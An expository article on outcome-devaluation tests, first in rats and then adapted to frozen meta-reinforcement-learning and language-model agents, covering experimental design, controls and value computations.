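# Showing a frozen agent that an outcome has become worthless: outcome devaluation within an episode

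## The devaluation test in animals and why it withholds the outcome

Outcome devaluation is a procedure for studying animal learning. An experimenter trains an animal to perform an action that produces something it wants, usually food. Psychologists call what the action produces its outcome, and they distinguish the outcome from its value, which is how much the animal wants it. A rat's desire for sucrose pellets, for example, can change within an hour. After training, the experimenter makes the food unattractive without letting the animal perform the action, and then gives it the chance to act again. If the animal acts less than before, it was acting at least partly for the outcome. If it acts as much as before, it may be performing a learned response that no longer depends on the outcome.

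Training by reward can leave the same doubt about an AI agent. If handing in red tokens earns points, an agent will learn to collect red tokens, and it may come to pursue them for their own sake rather than as a means to points. Its behaviour in training can't show which it is doing, because the tokens always earn points there. Making the tokens worthless can help to distinguish the two cases. Researchers can try this even on a frozen agent, a trained network whose weights no longer change, provided that the agent observes the tokens' loss of value while it runs. Most of what researchers know about how such a test works, and how it can mislead, comes from experiments on rats.

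### Goal-directed action and habit

In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues review the 1980s theory behind most of this work. According to this theory, a rat that learns to press a lever for food forms two links. One connects the response to its outcome, so the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it. The other connects the surroundings to the response, so the lever alone can trigger pressing.

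An animal performs a goal-directed action because it has learned that the action produces an outcome and because that outcome is currently worth having. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers directly, without any evaluation of the outcome. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) describes this as the traditional understanding of the term. Watson and colleagues give the example of someone who sets out on a weekend to visit a friend and drives to work instead. A food reward helps to build a habit, but once the habit exists, the food plays no further part in producing the response, so lowering the food's value should leave the response unchanged.

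The theory also predicts that actions start out goal-directed and become habits with repetition. Some evidence supports this. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less on days when the experimenters had already fed them the drink it used to earn. Simulated agents can show the same pattern. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, the experimenters moved an agent's goal from a maze's left exit to its right exit after 40,000 to 320,000 steps of training. Agents with less training were more goal-directed in the first trials after the change. In rats, the effect of long training is less reliable than textbooks suggest. Watson and colleagues report that later experimenters have had difficulty replicating the classic demonstration.

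### From one lever to two

Adams and Dickinson (1981), working at Cambridge, first reported the devaluation effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and the other delivered whatever the rat did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then taught the experimental group an aversion to the food the lever had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food, by making the rats ill after they ate it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe this method in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. An injection of lithium chloride causes the illness, and over several pairings the rat eats less and less of the food. When the lever came back, now delivering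 nothing, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

The control group had also been ill and had also learned to avoid a food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite can explain why the other group pressed the lever less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining difference was whether the lever had earned the avoided food, so the rats must have remembered which food it earned. This counted against the view that a reward merely strengthens a response and is not part of what the animal learns.

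Experimenters now often measure goal-directed action with two levers and two foods, and devalue one food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019) used this design in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* to find out which brain connections rats need for this behaviour. Their procedure is typical and they describe it in full.

Over ten daily sessions, each rat learned that one lever earned grain pellets and the other sucrose pellets. Only one lever was present at a time, for ten minutes or until the rat had earned 20 pellets, and each lever appeared twice per session. At first every press produced a pellet. The experimenters then lowered the chance of a pellet per press in steps to one in five, one in ten and finally one in twenty. Pressing dies out quickly when food stops, but as Watson and colleagues point out, rewarding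 only some presses in training keeps it going long enough for the experimenter to count the presses.

The day after training ended, each rat spent an hour in a separate feeding cage with 15 grams of one of the foods. During this exposure phase, the rat experienced the food's loss of value with no lever in reach. Immediately afterwards it went back to the training chamber for ten minutes, where both levers were present but neither delivered anything. Psychologists call this an extinction test.

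The rats had brain lesions that cut communication between two regions in half the groups and left it possible in the other half. At this stage the lesions made no difference. In both experiments, one with 14 rats and one with 19, the animals preferred the lever whose food had kept its value, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. The procedure has changed little since. In *CRF Receptor Type 1 Modulates the Nigrostriatal Dopamine Projection and Facilitates Cognitive*, Becchi, Burton and colleagues (2026) fed their rats for 45 minutes instead of an hour, then ran the same ten-minute test with two levers. These rats also pressed the valued lever more.

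To compare animals that press at different overall rates, experimenters often reduce the result to a single number. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons to impair*, use this devaluation index:

(valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

Suppose a rat presses the valued lever 60 times and the devalued lever 20 times. Its index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20) = 40 / 80 = 0.5. A rat that presses both levers equally scores 0, one that presses only the valued lever scores 1, and one that presses the devalued lever more gets a negative score. A less active rat that presses the valued lever 6 times and the devalued lever 2 times also scores 0.5, because it divides its presses in the same proportion. A plain difference would give 40 for the first rat and 4 for the less active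 one. However, the index does not show the total number of presses, and eight presses are a poor basis for any conclusion.

### What the extinction test excludes

The test withholds the outcome because delivering it would let ordinary trial and error change the animal's behaviour during the test. Suppose a rat has just eaten its fill of grain and presses the left lever purely out of habit, and the lever still delivers grain. Each press brings an unappetising pellet, which makes the next press a little less likely. After some minutes the rat has largely abandoned the lever, and its record resembles that of a rat that knew from the start what the lever would bring.

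In the extinction test, no pellet follows any press, so the rat cannot learn during the test that the left lever now yields something bad. It learns only that pressing earns nothing, and it learns this equally about both levers. If it still favours one lever, the preference must come from two things it learned earlier, since neither alone would tell it which lever to prefer. In training it learned which lever earned grain, and in the feeding cage, with no lever present, it came to want grain less.

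Some experimenters test animals first without the outcome and then with it, which shows why the outcome is withheld. LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013), in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation and Induces Habitual*, gave rats a course of cocaine or saline injections and later trained them on a single lever. Each rat took the test twice, once full of the pellets the lever earned and once full of a different pellet. The test began with 5 minutes of extinction. For the next 25 minutes, pressing the lever again earned its usual pellets, which became available at random intervals averaging 30 seconds.

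In the extinction phase, the saline rats pressed less when the devalued pellet was the one their lever had earned, while the cocaine rats pressed about equally in both conditions. LeBlanc and colleagues conclude that the cocaine rats were acting out of habit. Once pressing earned pellets again, devaluation reduced pressing overall, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. There were hints that the cocaine rats still adjusted less, but LeBlanc and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from them. If they had run only the rewarded phase, they would have had no firm evidence that the groups differed.

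Balleine and colleagues found an even plainer contrast between extinction and rewarded tests in the same animals. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence, with the order varying between rats, and in one session the sequence earned a sucrose solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight afterwards. The other half received it six hours later, which was too late to turn them against the sucrose. In the extinction test the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often. In a later session, the sequence earned sucrose again. Both groups started at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion soon cut back on both actions. The rewarded test therefore showed an effect on the first action that was absent in the extinction test, and this effect came from tasting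 the sucrose.

The drawback of withholding the outcome is that a rat learns during the test that pressing no longer works, and it presses both levers less and less. A frozen agent that keeps a record of the episode can learn this too. LeBlanc and colleagues found that rats pressed markedly less in their second test than in their first. Watson and colleagues add that the gap between the levers is often widest early on and shrinks as pressing declines, so an experimenter who counts presses over a longer period is more likely to find no difference and infer a habit. The earliest responses are therefore the most informative, especially the first choice, which the animal makes before it has learned anything from the test.

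### Which lever, which food, which day

A rat may prefer the valued lever simply because it likes the left side of the chamber. Experimenters control for this by counterbalancing, which means spreading every arbitrary feature of the design evenly over the animals. In Fresno and colleagues, the left lever earned grain for some rats and sucrose for the others. Within each arrangement, half the rats filled up on grain before the first test and half on sucrose. Every rat then took a second test with the other food devalued. A liking for one side or for sucrose therefore adds equally to the valued and devalued totals, and the decline in pressing from the first test to the second reduces both equally.

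The choice between satiety and illness is harder to control for. Satiety wears off, so the experimenter can devalue each food in turn in the same animal. But it also lowers hunger in general, which is one reason to have a second food for comparison. An aversion from illness lasts, and experimenters usually compare separate groups of animals. Researchers who study habits tend to prefer illness, partly because, according to Watson and colleagues, being full may feel like a change of situation and bring an animal back under goal-directed control. With people, an experimenter can also announce that an outcome now loses them points.

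The number of levers matters at least as much. With one lever, a rat that doesn't know what the lever does may still press less, because the chamber reminds it of a food it no longer wants and so lowers its motivation. Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure on Adaptive*, point out that with two levers the chamber is associated with both foods, so it cannot favour either lever. They gave three groups of ten rats saline or one of two doses of cocaine, trained them on two levers, and tested them with 5 minutes of extinction followed by 15 rewarded minutes. Every group avoided the devalued lever in both phases, so the earlier finding that cocaine produces habits did not carry over to a situation with a choice.

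Training rats on two levers biases the test against finding habits, because rats that learn two actions for two outcomes rarely develop them. Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025) used both one-lever and two-lever training in *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*. Healthy control rats at ordinary levels of hunger favoured the valued lever after training on two levers and devaluation by satiety. Another set of control rats learned to press a single lever that delivered a reward at unpredictable intervals, and devaluation by illness did not reliably change their pressing. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the number of levers alone can't be credited for the different results. Still, the comparison shows that a single result applies to an action with a particular training history, not to rats in general.

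### Checking that the outcome lost its value

If a rat presses both levers equally, the devaluation may have failed and the rat may still like both foods. The consumption test checks for this. After the extinction test, Fresno and colleagues returned each rat to the feeding cage with 10 grams of each food and weighed what it ate in ten minutes. If the rat leaves the devalued food and eats the other, the devaluation worked. *Early-Stage Corticostriatal Hyperactivity Impairs Cognitive Flexibility Alongside Striatal Cholinergic Dysfunction in an* reports the same test in mice, with 50 pellets of each kind.

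After the first round of tests, Fresno and colleagues swapped the outcomes, so that the lever that had earned grain now earned sucrose, and vice versa. They then trained the rats for five more sessions. In a new extinction test, one group of rats with disconnected brain regions pressed both levers about equally. The same rats ate far more of the valued food in the consumption test, which showed that they knew which food they wanted and that their equal pressing had another cause.

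Rats that press both levers equally after the levers' foods are swapped are not necessarily acting out of habit. Fresno and colleagues note that rats which had missed the swap would have avoided the lever that used to earn the devalued food. Their rats instead pressed both levers less, which suggests that they could no longer tell which lever earned which food. Ma and colleagues found a similar lack of preference after a swap in rats with a history of heavy alcohol drinking, and called it more consistent with habit. Equal pressing alone cannot decide between these readings. Watson and colleagues warn that an animal that is confused, has not learned the relations, or is trying out its options will also fail to favour the valued lever. A clear preference is positive evidence of goal-directed control, whereas habit is usually inferred from finding no difference.

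Experimenters who test people often seem to mistake a weak devaluation for a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examined earlier experiments in which many participants kept working for a snack they had supposedly eaten too much of. Average ratings of the snack had fallen, but an average can fall while some people still want to eat the food or take it home. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made the devalued outcome a monetary loss. Far fewer of the 107 participants in the main analysis seemed to act out of habit, and those who did tended to be those for whom the devaluation had been less effective. Reanalysis of the two earlier data sets showed the same relation. Experimenters therefore have to check the devaluation for each participant instead of relying on a group average.

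Even an effective aversion may not reduce lever pressing. Balleine and colleagues review a series of experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then fell ill. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again before the test pressed less. They propose that the illness leaves a latent aversion, and that the rat discovers sucrose has become unpleasant only when it next drinks some. Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues explain the difference by how close an action is to the delivery of the food. Their own second experiment fits this explanation, since tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action in the sequence but not the second. If they are right, a consumption test held after the extinction test can miss the problem, because the rat may first taste the devalued sucrose during the consumption test. The exposure phase has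 to let the animal experience the devalued outcome before the levers return.

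## How a frozen agent learns and how it is shown a worthless outcome

A frozen agent's weights, which set the strength of the connections in its network, don't change during a devaluation test. Anything the agent learns about a worthless outcome must therefore be stored in the network's temporary activity or in a record of the episode that the network reads. Meta-reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents can both learn this way, an ability they acquire through earlier training.

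### Two loops of learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. Ordinarily, the agent trains on a single task until it performs well, but in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) it trains on many related tasks. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each episode begins with a new task, drawn at random, and a reset of the network's internal state. The agent isn't told which task it has drawn, so it gets the most reward if it uses the early steps of the episode to identify the task. Over thousands of episodes, training favours weights that make the network do this.

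Learning happens in two loops. The outer loop runs across episodes and changes the network's weights. The inner loop runs within an episode and changes only the network's activations, the temporary signals that pass through it. Freezing the weights stops the outer loop, but the inner loop continues.

In a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened, one step of the inner loop has this form:

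h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Here h_t is the summary, or hidden state, at step t. The network uses f to compute it from the previous summary h_{t−1}, the current observation o_t, the agent's previous action a_{t−1} and the reward r_{t−1} that followed. The agent chooses its next action using its policy π(a | h_t), which gives the probability of each action. Freezing the weights fixes f and π, but h_t still changes at every step, so the same network can press a lever at step 10 and not press it at step 50.

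During training, the reward is an input to the network and also guides changes to its weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. A reward of zero then can't weaken any connection, and it affects behaviour only because training produced weights that respond to it. Devaluation can therefore work only by giving the agent information about the outcome's value.

The classic demonstration used a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, or arms, that pay out with different and unknown probabilities. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that part of the brain learns through the same two loops, and used the bandit to show how the loops work. They trained a recurrent network on a series of bandits with new payout probabilities in every episode, then froze its weights and tested it on more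 bandits. The frozen network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, more slowly when the arms paid out 60% and 40% of the time than when they paid out 75% and 25%. Since the weights could not change, the network must have learned through changes in its activations.

The 2016 experiments show how good this learning was. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 100 choices each, and the test used 300 new episodes. Wang and colleagues scored the agents by regret, the reward an agent can expect to lose by choosing the worse arm:

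regret = sum over all choices of (payout probability of the best arm − payout probability of the chosen arm)

If one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so six such choices give a regret of 3. The best five of 100 training runs had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms designed for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, which is the optimal solution. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

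The inner loop can differ from the training procedure that produced it. In one of the 2018 simulations, the training procedure changed the weights with a learning rate of 0.00005, while Wang and colleagues estimated that the frozen network revised its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher. The inner loop also depends on the training tasks. A network trained on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1 found the better arm faster, because it could use what it learned about one arm to infer the other's probability.

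Many newer agents use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It keeps a record of the episode, called the context, and can consult any part of it at every step. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of such an agent as

π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), with θ fixed

where θ stands for the weights and C_t for the context. In the simplest case, which *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the context starts empty and grows at each step by the latest state, action and reward. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they usually count recurrent meta-RL as an early form of it.

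A recurrent network compresses the episode into a summary of fixed size, which may not preserve a token's colour if colour never mattered in training. A transformer still has the colour in its context, if the context is long enough, but may not have learned to attend to it.

### The episode in a language-model agent

A language-model agent relies on a program that writes its instructions, past actions and their results into the model's context as text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a simple version in which a fixed template turns each past attempt and its reward into a short passage. The model reads all these passages before it tries again, so its behaviour can change between attempts while its weights stay the same.

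Researchers who test frozen agents often use "episode" for a single attempt at a task, but an agent's memory can last much longer. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra kept written notes through 20 attempts at each of several household and assembly tasks. For a devaluation test, all 20 attempts belong to one episode, because what the agent learned in the first can still affect the last. The episode ends only when someone clears the notes, so a tester who makes red tokens worthless in one run and blue tokens in the next has to clear the notes between runs.

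The same experiment shows that such an agent does not always learn from a score. In one condition the agent saw its official result after every attempt, and in the other it never did. When it saw the results, it succeeded more often at installing a gear (65% against 25%) but less often at putting a peg in a hole (65% against 90%). With 20 attempts per condition, chance may explain part of these differences. Still, the agent succeeded in 95% of its attempts at a dishwasher task without ever seeing a score, so if its behaviour changes, a tester can't assume that a zero in the record caused the change.

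Run and Ding count a language model as an agent of this kind only if it acts repeatedly in some environment, receives feedback and uses that feedback in later decisions, so not every chatbot with a memory qualifies.

### The lever and the token

Suppose an agent faces two levers. The left lever gives a red token and the right lever gives a blue one. The tokens are the outcomes, and each is worth the reward that comes with it, which is 1 at first. Red tokens then become worthless, although the left lever would still produce them.

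The table lists the inputs that matter in each phase. It leaves out the learning-phase steps where the agent sees the levers and chooses one.

| Phase | Observation | Previous action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | red token | pressed left | 1 |
| Learning | blue token | pressed right | 1 |
| Exposure | red token, no levers | waited | 0 |
| Exposure | blue token, no levers | waited | 1 |
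| Test, before the first choice | both levers, no token | waited | 0 |

The learning and exposure rows repeat several times, in varying order. An agent of this kind must act at every step, so its action in the exposure phase is to wait. It waits before both tokens, so it can't infer from its own action which token has lost its worth. In the test phase both levers are back, but pressing them produces no token or reward.

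At the first choice in the test, the agent's hidden state or context can hold information from the learning and exposure phases but nothing about what the levers do in the test. Both levers earned 1 in the learning phase, and no lever was present in the exposure phase, so the agent, like the rat, must combine information from the two phases to have a good reason to prefer the right lever.

People have taken tests with the same three phases. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews an experiment in which participants learned two-part sequences, then relearned only the second half of each, and finally chose again at the start. The relearning phase matches the exposure phase here, because it changed what the later part of a sequence was worth while participants did not repeat the action that led to it.

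A frozen agent also allows a comparison that is impossible with a rat. The tester can run the same network through two episodes that are identical except that red becomes worthless in one and blue in the other. Run and Ding recommend this kind of comparison for any claim that an agent learns in context. The policy receives the same observation with two different contexts, and its actions should change in the direction that the contexts imply. For the levers, the effect of devaluation on the first choice is

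π(left | blue worthless) − π(left | red worthless)

Suppose an agent presses left with probability 0.8 after blue becomes worthless and with probability 0.3 after red becomes worthless. Its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If a general preference for the left lever raised both probabilities by 0.1, the score would stay the same.

### Ways to deliver the news

Giving the agent the token with zero reward, as in the table, comes closest to feeding a rat in a separate cage. This method needs no language and works with any agent that receives the token and the reward as separate inputs. But the agent has to treat the token it receives in the exposure phase as the same kind that the lever produces. It might instead learn that red tokens are worthless when no levers are present. The agent may also learn little from a single zero if rewards in its training tasks depended on chance, so the tester should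 repeat the exposure.

A written statement such as "Red tokens are now worth nothing" is quicker and suits a language-model agent. It leaves no doubt about the change, but it makes the test easier. Run and Ding point out that when a clear signal announces every change, success mostly shows that an agent can follow instructions or read a prompt. An agent that can learn of the change only from rewards must also notice it and revise its earlier conclusions. The two versions therefore support different claims, even if the agent makes the same choice in both.

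For a devaluation test, the statement must also name the token and leave out the lever. If the agent is told "The left lever is no longer worth pressing", it can avoid that lever without knowing anything about tokens. Much of the feedback that language-model agents receive is of this kind. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights were told after each task whether they had succeeded, and after a failure they could also receive the correct sequence of actions. An agent can copy that sequence without representing what any of the actions produces.

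Changing an internal need is the closest match to devaluation by satiety. The agent's observations could include a gauge for each colour, with a red token earning 1 when the red gauge is low and 0 when it is full. The tester then fills the red gauge without showing any token. This works only if the agent already knows that a red token is worth nothing when the red gauge is full. It may have learned this in training, if the gauges always worked the same way, or earlier in the episode, if it received a red token while the gauge was full.

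Giving zero reward after the agent presses the left lever looks like the most direct method, but it is ordinary reward learning. Consider an agent that stores one number for each lever, a cached value V, and has no record of tokens. After each press it moves the number for that lever part of the way towards the reward it received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose both values start at 1 and α is 0.5. Three unrewarded presses of the left lever lower its value to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. The agent now prefers the right lever, as it would if a bandit arm had stopped giving reward. A more capable agent might learn from the same presses that red tokens are worthless, but it would behave the same way, so the tester couldn't tell the two agents apart. In a proper exposure phase, the agent with cached values presses no lever, so both values stay at 1 and it shows no preference in the test.

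### An agent that sees only the reward

The bandit agents of 2016 could not have taken a devaluation test. According to Wang and colleagues, their only inputs were the last action, the last reward and the current trial number. Without the tokens, the learning phase in the table becomes "left, 1" and "right, 1", and the exposure phase becomes "waited, 0" and "waited, 1", so the agent cannot connect the zero to the left lever. Because the order of the tokens varies, it might have received the same inputs if blue had been the worthless token.

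The test is undefined for such an agent, because even an ideal learner would have no reason to prefer either lever. Equal pressing would therefore not show a habit, and a preference could only come from chance or bias. The success-or-failure verdict in *Learning on the Job* raises the same difficulty. An agent can learn from it that something went wrong, but not which outcome of its actions has lost its value.

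Showing the agent only the outcome, without a reward number, also causes trouble. Wang and colleagues remark that their network doesn't strictly need a number for the reward, and that any signal that reliably accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice. An agent could therefore learn which lever produces reward from the colour of the token alone, if red tokens had always come with reward. But a tester couldn't then show it that a red token had become worthless by setting the reward to zero, because the agent would see only the token, which looks the same as before. The tester would have to convey the change some other way, such as with a statement or a gauge.

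### Rats that have to taste the food first

Rats face a version of the gauge problem. After a change in hunger or thirst, they often go on pressing as before until they have consumed the food or drink in their new state. Psychologists call what the rats learn from this "incentive learning". The illness experiments that Balleine and colleagues reviewed are one example. Experiments on thirst show the same thing without making the food unpleasant.

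Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, gave 32 rats a flavoured drink before any lever training. For six days the rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and unlimited water. Half received the drink only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days with unlimited water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Half of each group got unlimited water again the day before the extinction test.

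Reduced thirst lowered pressing only in rats that had already had the drink when they weren't thirsty. With unlimited water, these rats pressed 40% as often as in their last training session, while rats that had only ever had the drink when thirsty pressed 107% as often. The two groups that were still thirsty came in between, at 53% and 66%. In the extinction test, the well-watered rats without the earlier experience behaved as if the drink were still worth as much to them as when they were thirsty.

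Another experiment, with 36 rats, showed that the effect depends on which action earns which drink. Before they ever saw the lever or the chain, the rats tasted one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty. They then learned to press the lever for one drink and pull the chain for the other. When Lopez and colleagues tested them with plenty of water, the rats mainly reduced the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. They must therefore have connected that drink's lower value with an action they learned after tasting it.

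Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar findings for hunger, illness, drug states, warmth and sex. They propose that a rat's knowledge of what an action produces is not directly connected to its bodily needs, so the rat has to feel the effect of consuming the outcome before a change in need can alter its choice of action. *On the origin of the reward function* likewise concludes that animals learn in which states an outcome is desirable.

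*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts these results with an experiment in which rats deprived of salt acted as if they knew that very salty water would now be satisfying, although they had never tasted it in that state. The findings may be compatible, because Burton and Balleine hold that responses to a signal for food or drink can change as soon as the need changes, whereas actions performed to obtain an outcome usually can't.

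A frozen agent's training determines whether it has to receive a token to recognize that the token has become worthless. If the agent ignores a full red gauge, it may be acting out of something like habit, or it may never have learned what a full gauge means. Giving it a red token with zero reward while the gauge is full, before the levers return, rules out the second possibility.

### People who are told

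With people, experimenters often skip the tasting and announce the change. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, trained 74 students to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing a pedal with the left foot. The right side worked the same way. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that this wrist would receive no more shocks, so pressing that pedal no longer served any purpose.

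The test had only nine trials, three for each side and three with a harmless signal in the centre. No shocks followed on either side, but the students didn't know this, so they still had a reason to protect the connected wrist. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 100 how sure they had been that the disconnected side was safe. This rating serves the same purpose as the consumption test in rats, because a student who doubted the announcement had good reason to keep pressing. A tester can ask a language-model agent the same question after its first choice.

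Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, used a design very close to the tokens. Their 28 participants saw closed boxes with an animal pictured on the front, and learned by trial and error whether the left or right key opened each box. The correct key revealed a different animal and some points. A box with a flamingo on it might contain a donkey. The animal inside was the outcome and the points were its worth, so the experimenters could change the points without changing which key produced which animal.

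A red cross over an animal's picture meant that the animal no longer earned anything. In one test, participants saw two open boxes, one with its animal crossed out, and had to press the key that had produced the other animal. In another, they saw all six inner animals for five seconds, with two crossed out. Closed boxes then appeared for one second each, and participants had to respond only to those whose contents still had value. This test is harder because participants can't see what is inside each box and have little time to remember. Neither test gave feedback after individual responses, and participants saw their total score only at the end.

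### Relations in the weights and relations in the context

To avoid the left lever after red has become worthless, the agent has to know that the left lever gives red. A frozen agent can have learned this during training or during the current episode. If the left lever gave red in every training episode, the outer loop could store this relation in the weights, and the agent would know it from the first step of a new episode. If the levers and colours were paired at random in each training episode, the weights could not contain the current pairing, so the agent would have to learn it in the episode's learning phase and keep it in its activations or context.

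Frozen networks can learn about things they have never seen. In another of the 2018 simulations, Wang and colleagues showed a network two unfamiliar images, one of which earned a reward, and replaced both after every six trials. Once trained, the network needed only one trial to learn which image to choose. Only 14 of 50 training runs reached this level, so the training method doesn't always produce this ability. The task required the network to learn only which image earned a reward, whereas a devaluation test requires it to learn what each lever produces.

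Leaving out the learning phase can show where a relation is stored. An agent that goes straight to the exposure phase and still avoids the left lever after red becomes worthless must already have the relation in its weights. *Contrast Matters* (2026) uses a similar check on language models. It compares a model's predictions with an empty context to its predictions with random examples in the context. The more alike they are, the more the model relies on its weights. The tester can also reverse the levers for one episode, so that left gives blue and right gives red. An agent that relies on its weights will then still avoid the left lever, when it should avoid the right one.

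Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks use information more flexibly when it is in their context than when they have learned it into their weights. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails to answer that Y is X's parent, but it infers this easily when the sentence is in its context. The paper reports a similar weakness in agents that learn their way around a maze and later have to reach an object that was not their goal before.

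Rats can do better, because they can learn where things are before they have any use for them. In early experiments that Lampinen and colleagues recount, rats explored a maze while they were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right places. When Lampinen and colleagues gave their networks a memory system that put the relevant past experience back into the context, the networks did better on many of the tasks where they had failed using their weights alone.

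If this carries over to the levers, an agent could have stored in its weights that the left lever gives red tokens and still fail to use that fact when red becomes worthless. During training it only needed to know that the left lever led to reward. The same agent might succeed if it saw the relation between lever and token again within the episode. Lampinen and colleagues did not test devaluation. They also acknowledge that other researchers have found models combining facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success. Their results are still a reason not to treat the two kinds of agent as equivalent.

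The worth of the tokens can become fixed in the weights too. If red tokens earned a reward of 1 at every step of every training episode, the agent never gained anything by checking whether they still did. Run and Ding warn that a frozen model may fail after a change in rewards because nothing in its training ever made old information out of date. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related hypothesis about early meta-RL agents, which performed well only on tasks similar to those in training. These agents may have identified the training task most like the new one and acted as if they were in it. If such an agent never encountered worthless tokens in training, the closest training task is one in which red tokens still earn reward, so the agent would keep pressing the left lever even if it could predict exactly what the lever produces.

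## Four computations that can produce the same change in behaviour

Suppose a frozen agent sees that red tokens have become worthless and then presses the right lever instead of the left. It may have inferred that the left lever produces red tokens and that they no longer earn anything. Or training may have taught it to press the right lever whenever it sees a worthless red token, which doesn't require knowing what either lever produces. At least four computations lead to the same first choice, and a tester has to change something other than the value of red tokens to tell them apart.

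### The levers in numbers

Suppose the left lever gives a red token 90% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and the right lever gives the same tokens with the probabilities reversed. A red token is worth 1 and a blue token 0.8, so the agent starts with a reason to prefer the left lever.

An agent with an outcome model calculates the value of each lever from the tokens it is likely to produce:

V(a) = sum over o of P(o | a, h) × u(o | h)

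Here a is an action, o is an outcome, and h is whatever the agent has retained from the episode in its hidden state or context. P(o | a, h) is the probability that the action produces the outcome, and u(o | h) is what the outcome is currently worth. Before devaluation, the values are

V(left) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.98

V(right) = (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82

In the exposure phase, the agent learns that red is now worth 0. The probabilities stay the same, so the values become

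V(left) = (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.08

V(right) = (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.72

The right lever is now the better one, although the agent has pressed neither lever since the change.

Many agents turn such values into choices with a rule called softmax, which makes the better lever more likely without making it certain:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(left) − V(right))))

A higher β makes the agent pick the better lever more consistently. With β at 5, this agent presses left 69% of the time before devaluation and 4% afterwards.

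An agent with cached values would still press left 69% of the time, because its stored values of 0.98 and 0.82 don't change during the exposure phase. This agent is the baseline, and a devaluation test can detect it.

### Three other ways to switch levers

An agent can also store a summary of where each action leads, which researchers call a successor representation. For each action, it records how often the agent can expect to reach each later state:

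M(a, s) = expected sum over t of γ^t × (1 if the agent is in state s at step t after action a, otherwise 0)

V(a) = sum over s of M(a, s) × R(s)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less, and R(s) is the current reward in state s. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows that this is a rearrangement of the ordinary formula for value, with the expected visits worked out first and the rewards added afterwards. A change in reward therefore affects every action at once. The drawback is a loss of flexibility. According to *Predictive representations*, an agent with a full model can answer almost any query about the future if it has enough time, whereas stored predictions give quick answers to only some queries.

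In the lever example, receiving a token counts as reaching a state. If we count steps from the token's arrival, nothing is discounted, so M(left, red) is 0.9 and M(left, blue) is 0.1. The value of the left lever then falls from 0.98 to 0.08, as it does with an outcome model. When only one step separates the lever from the token, the two computations are identical. Both involve an outcome representation, because the agent stores which token a lever tends to produce separately from what the token is worth.

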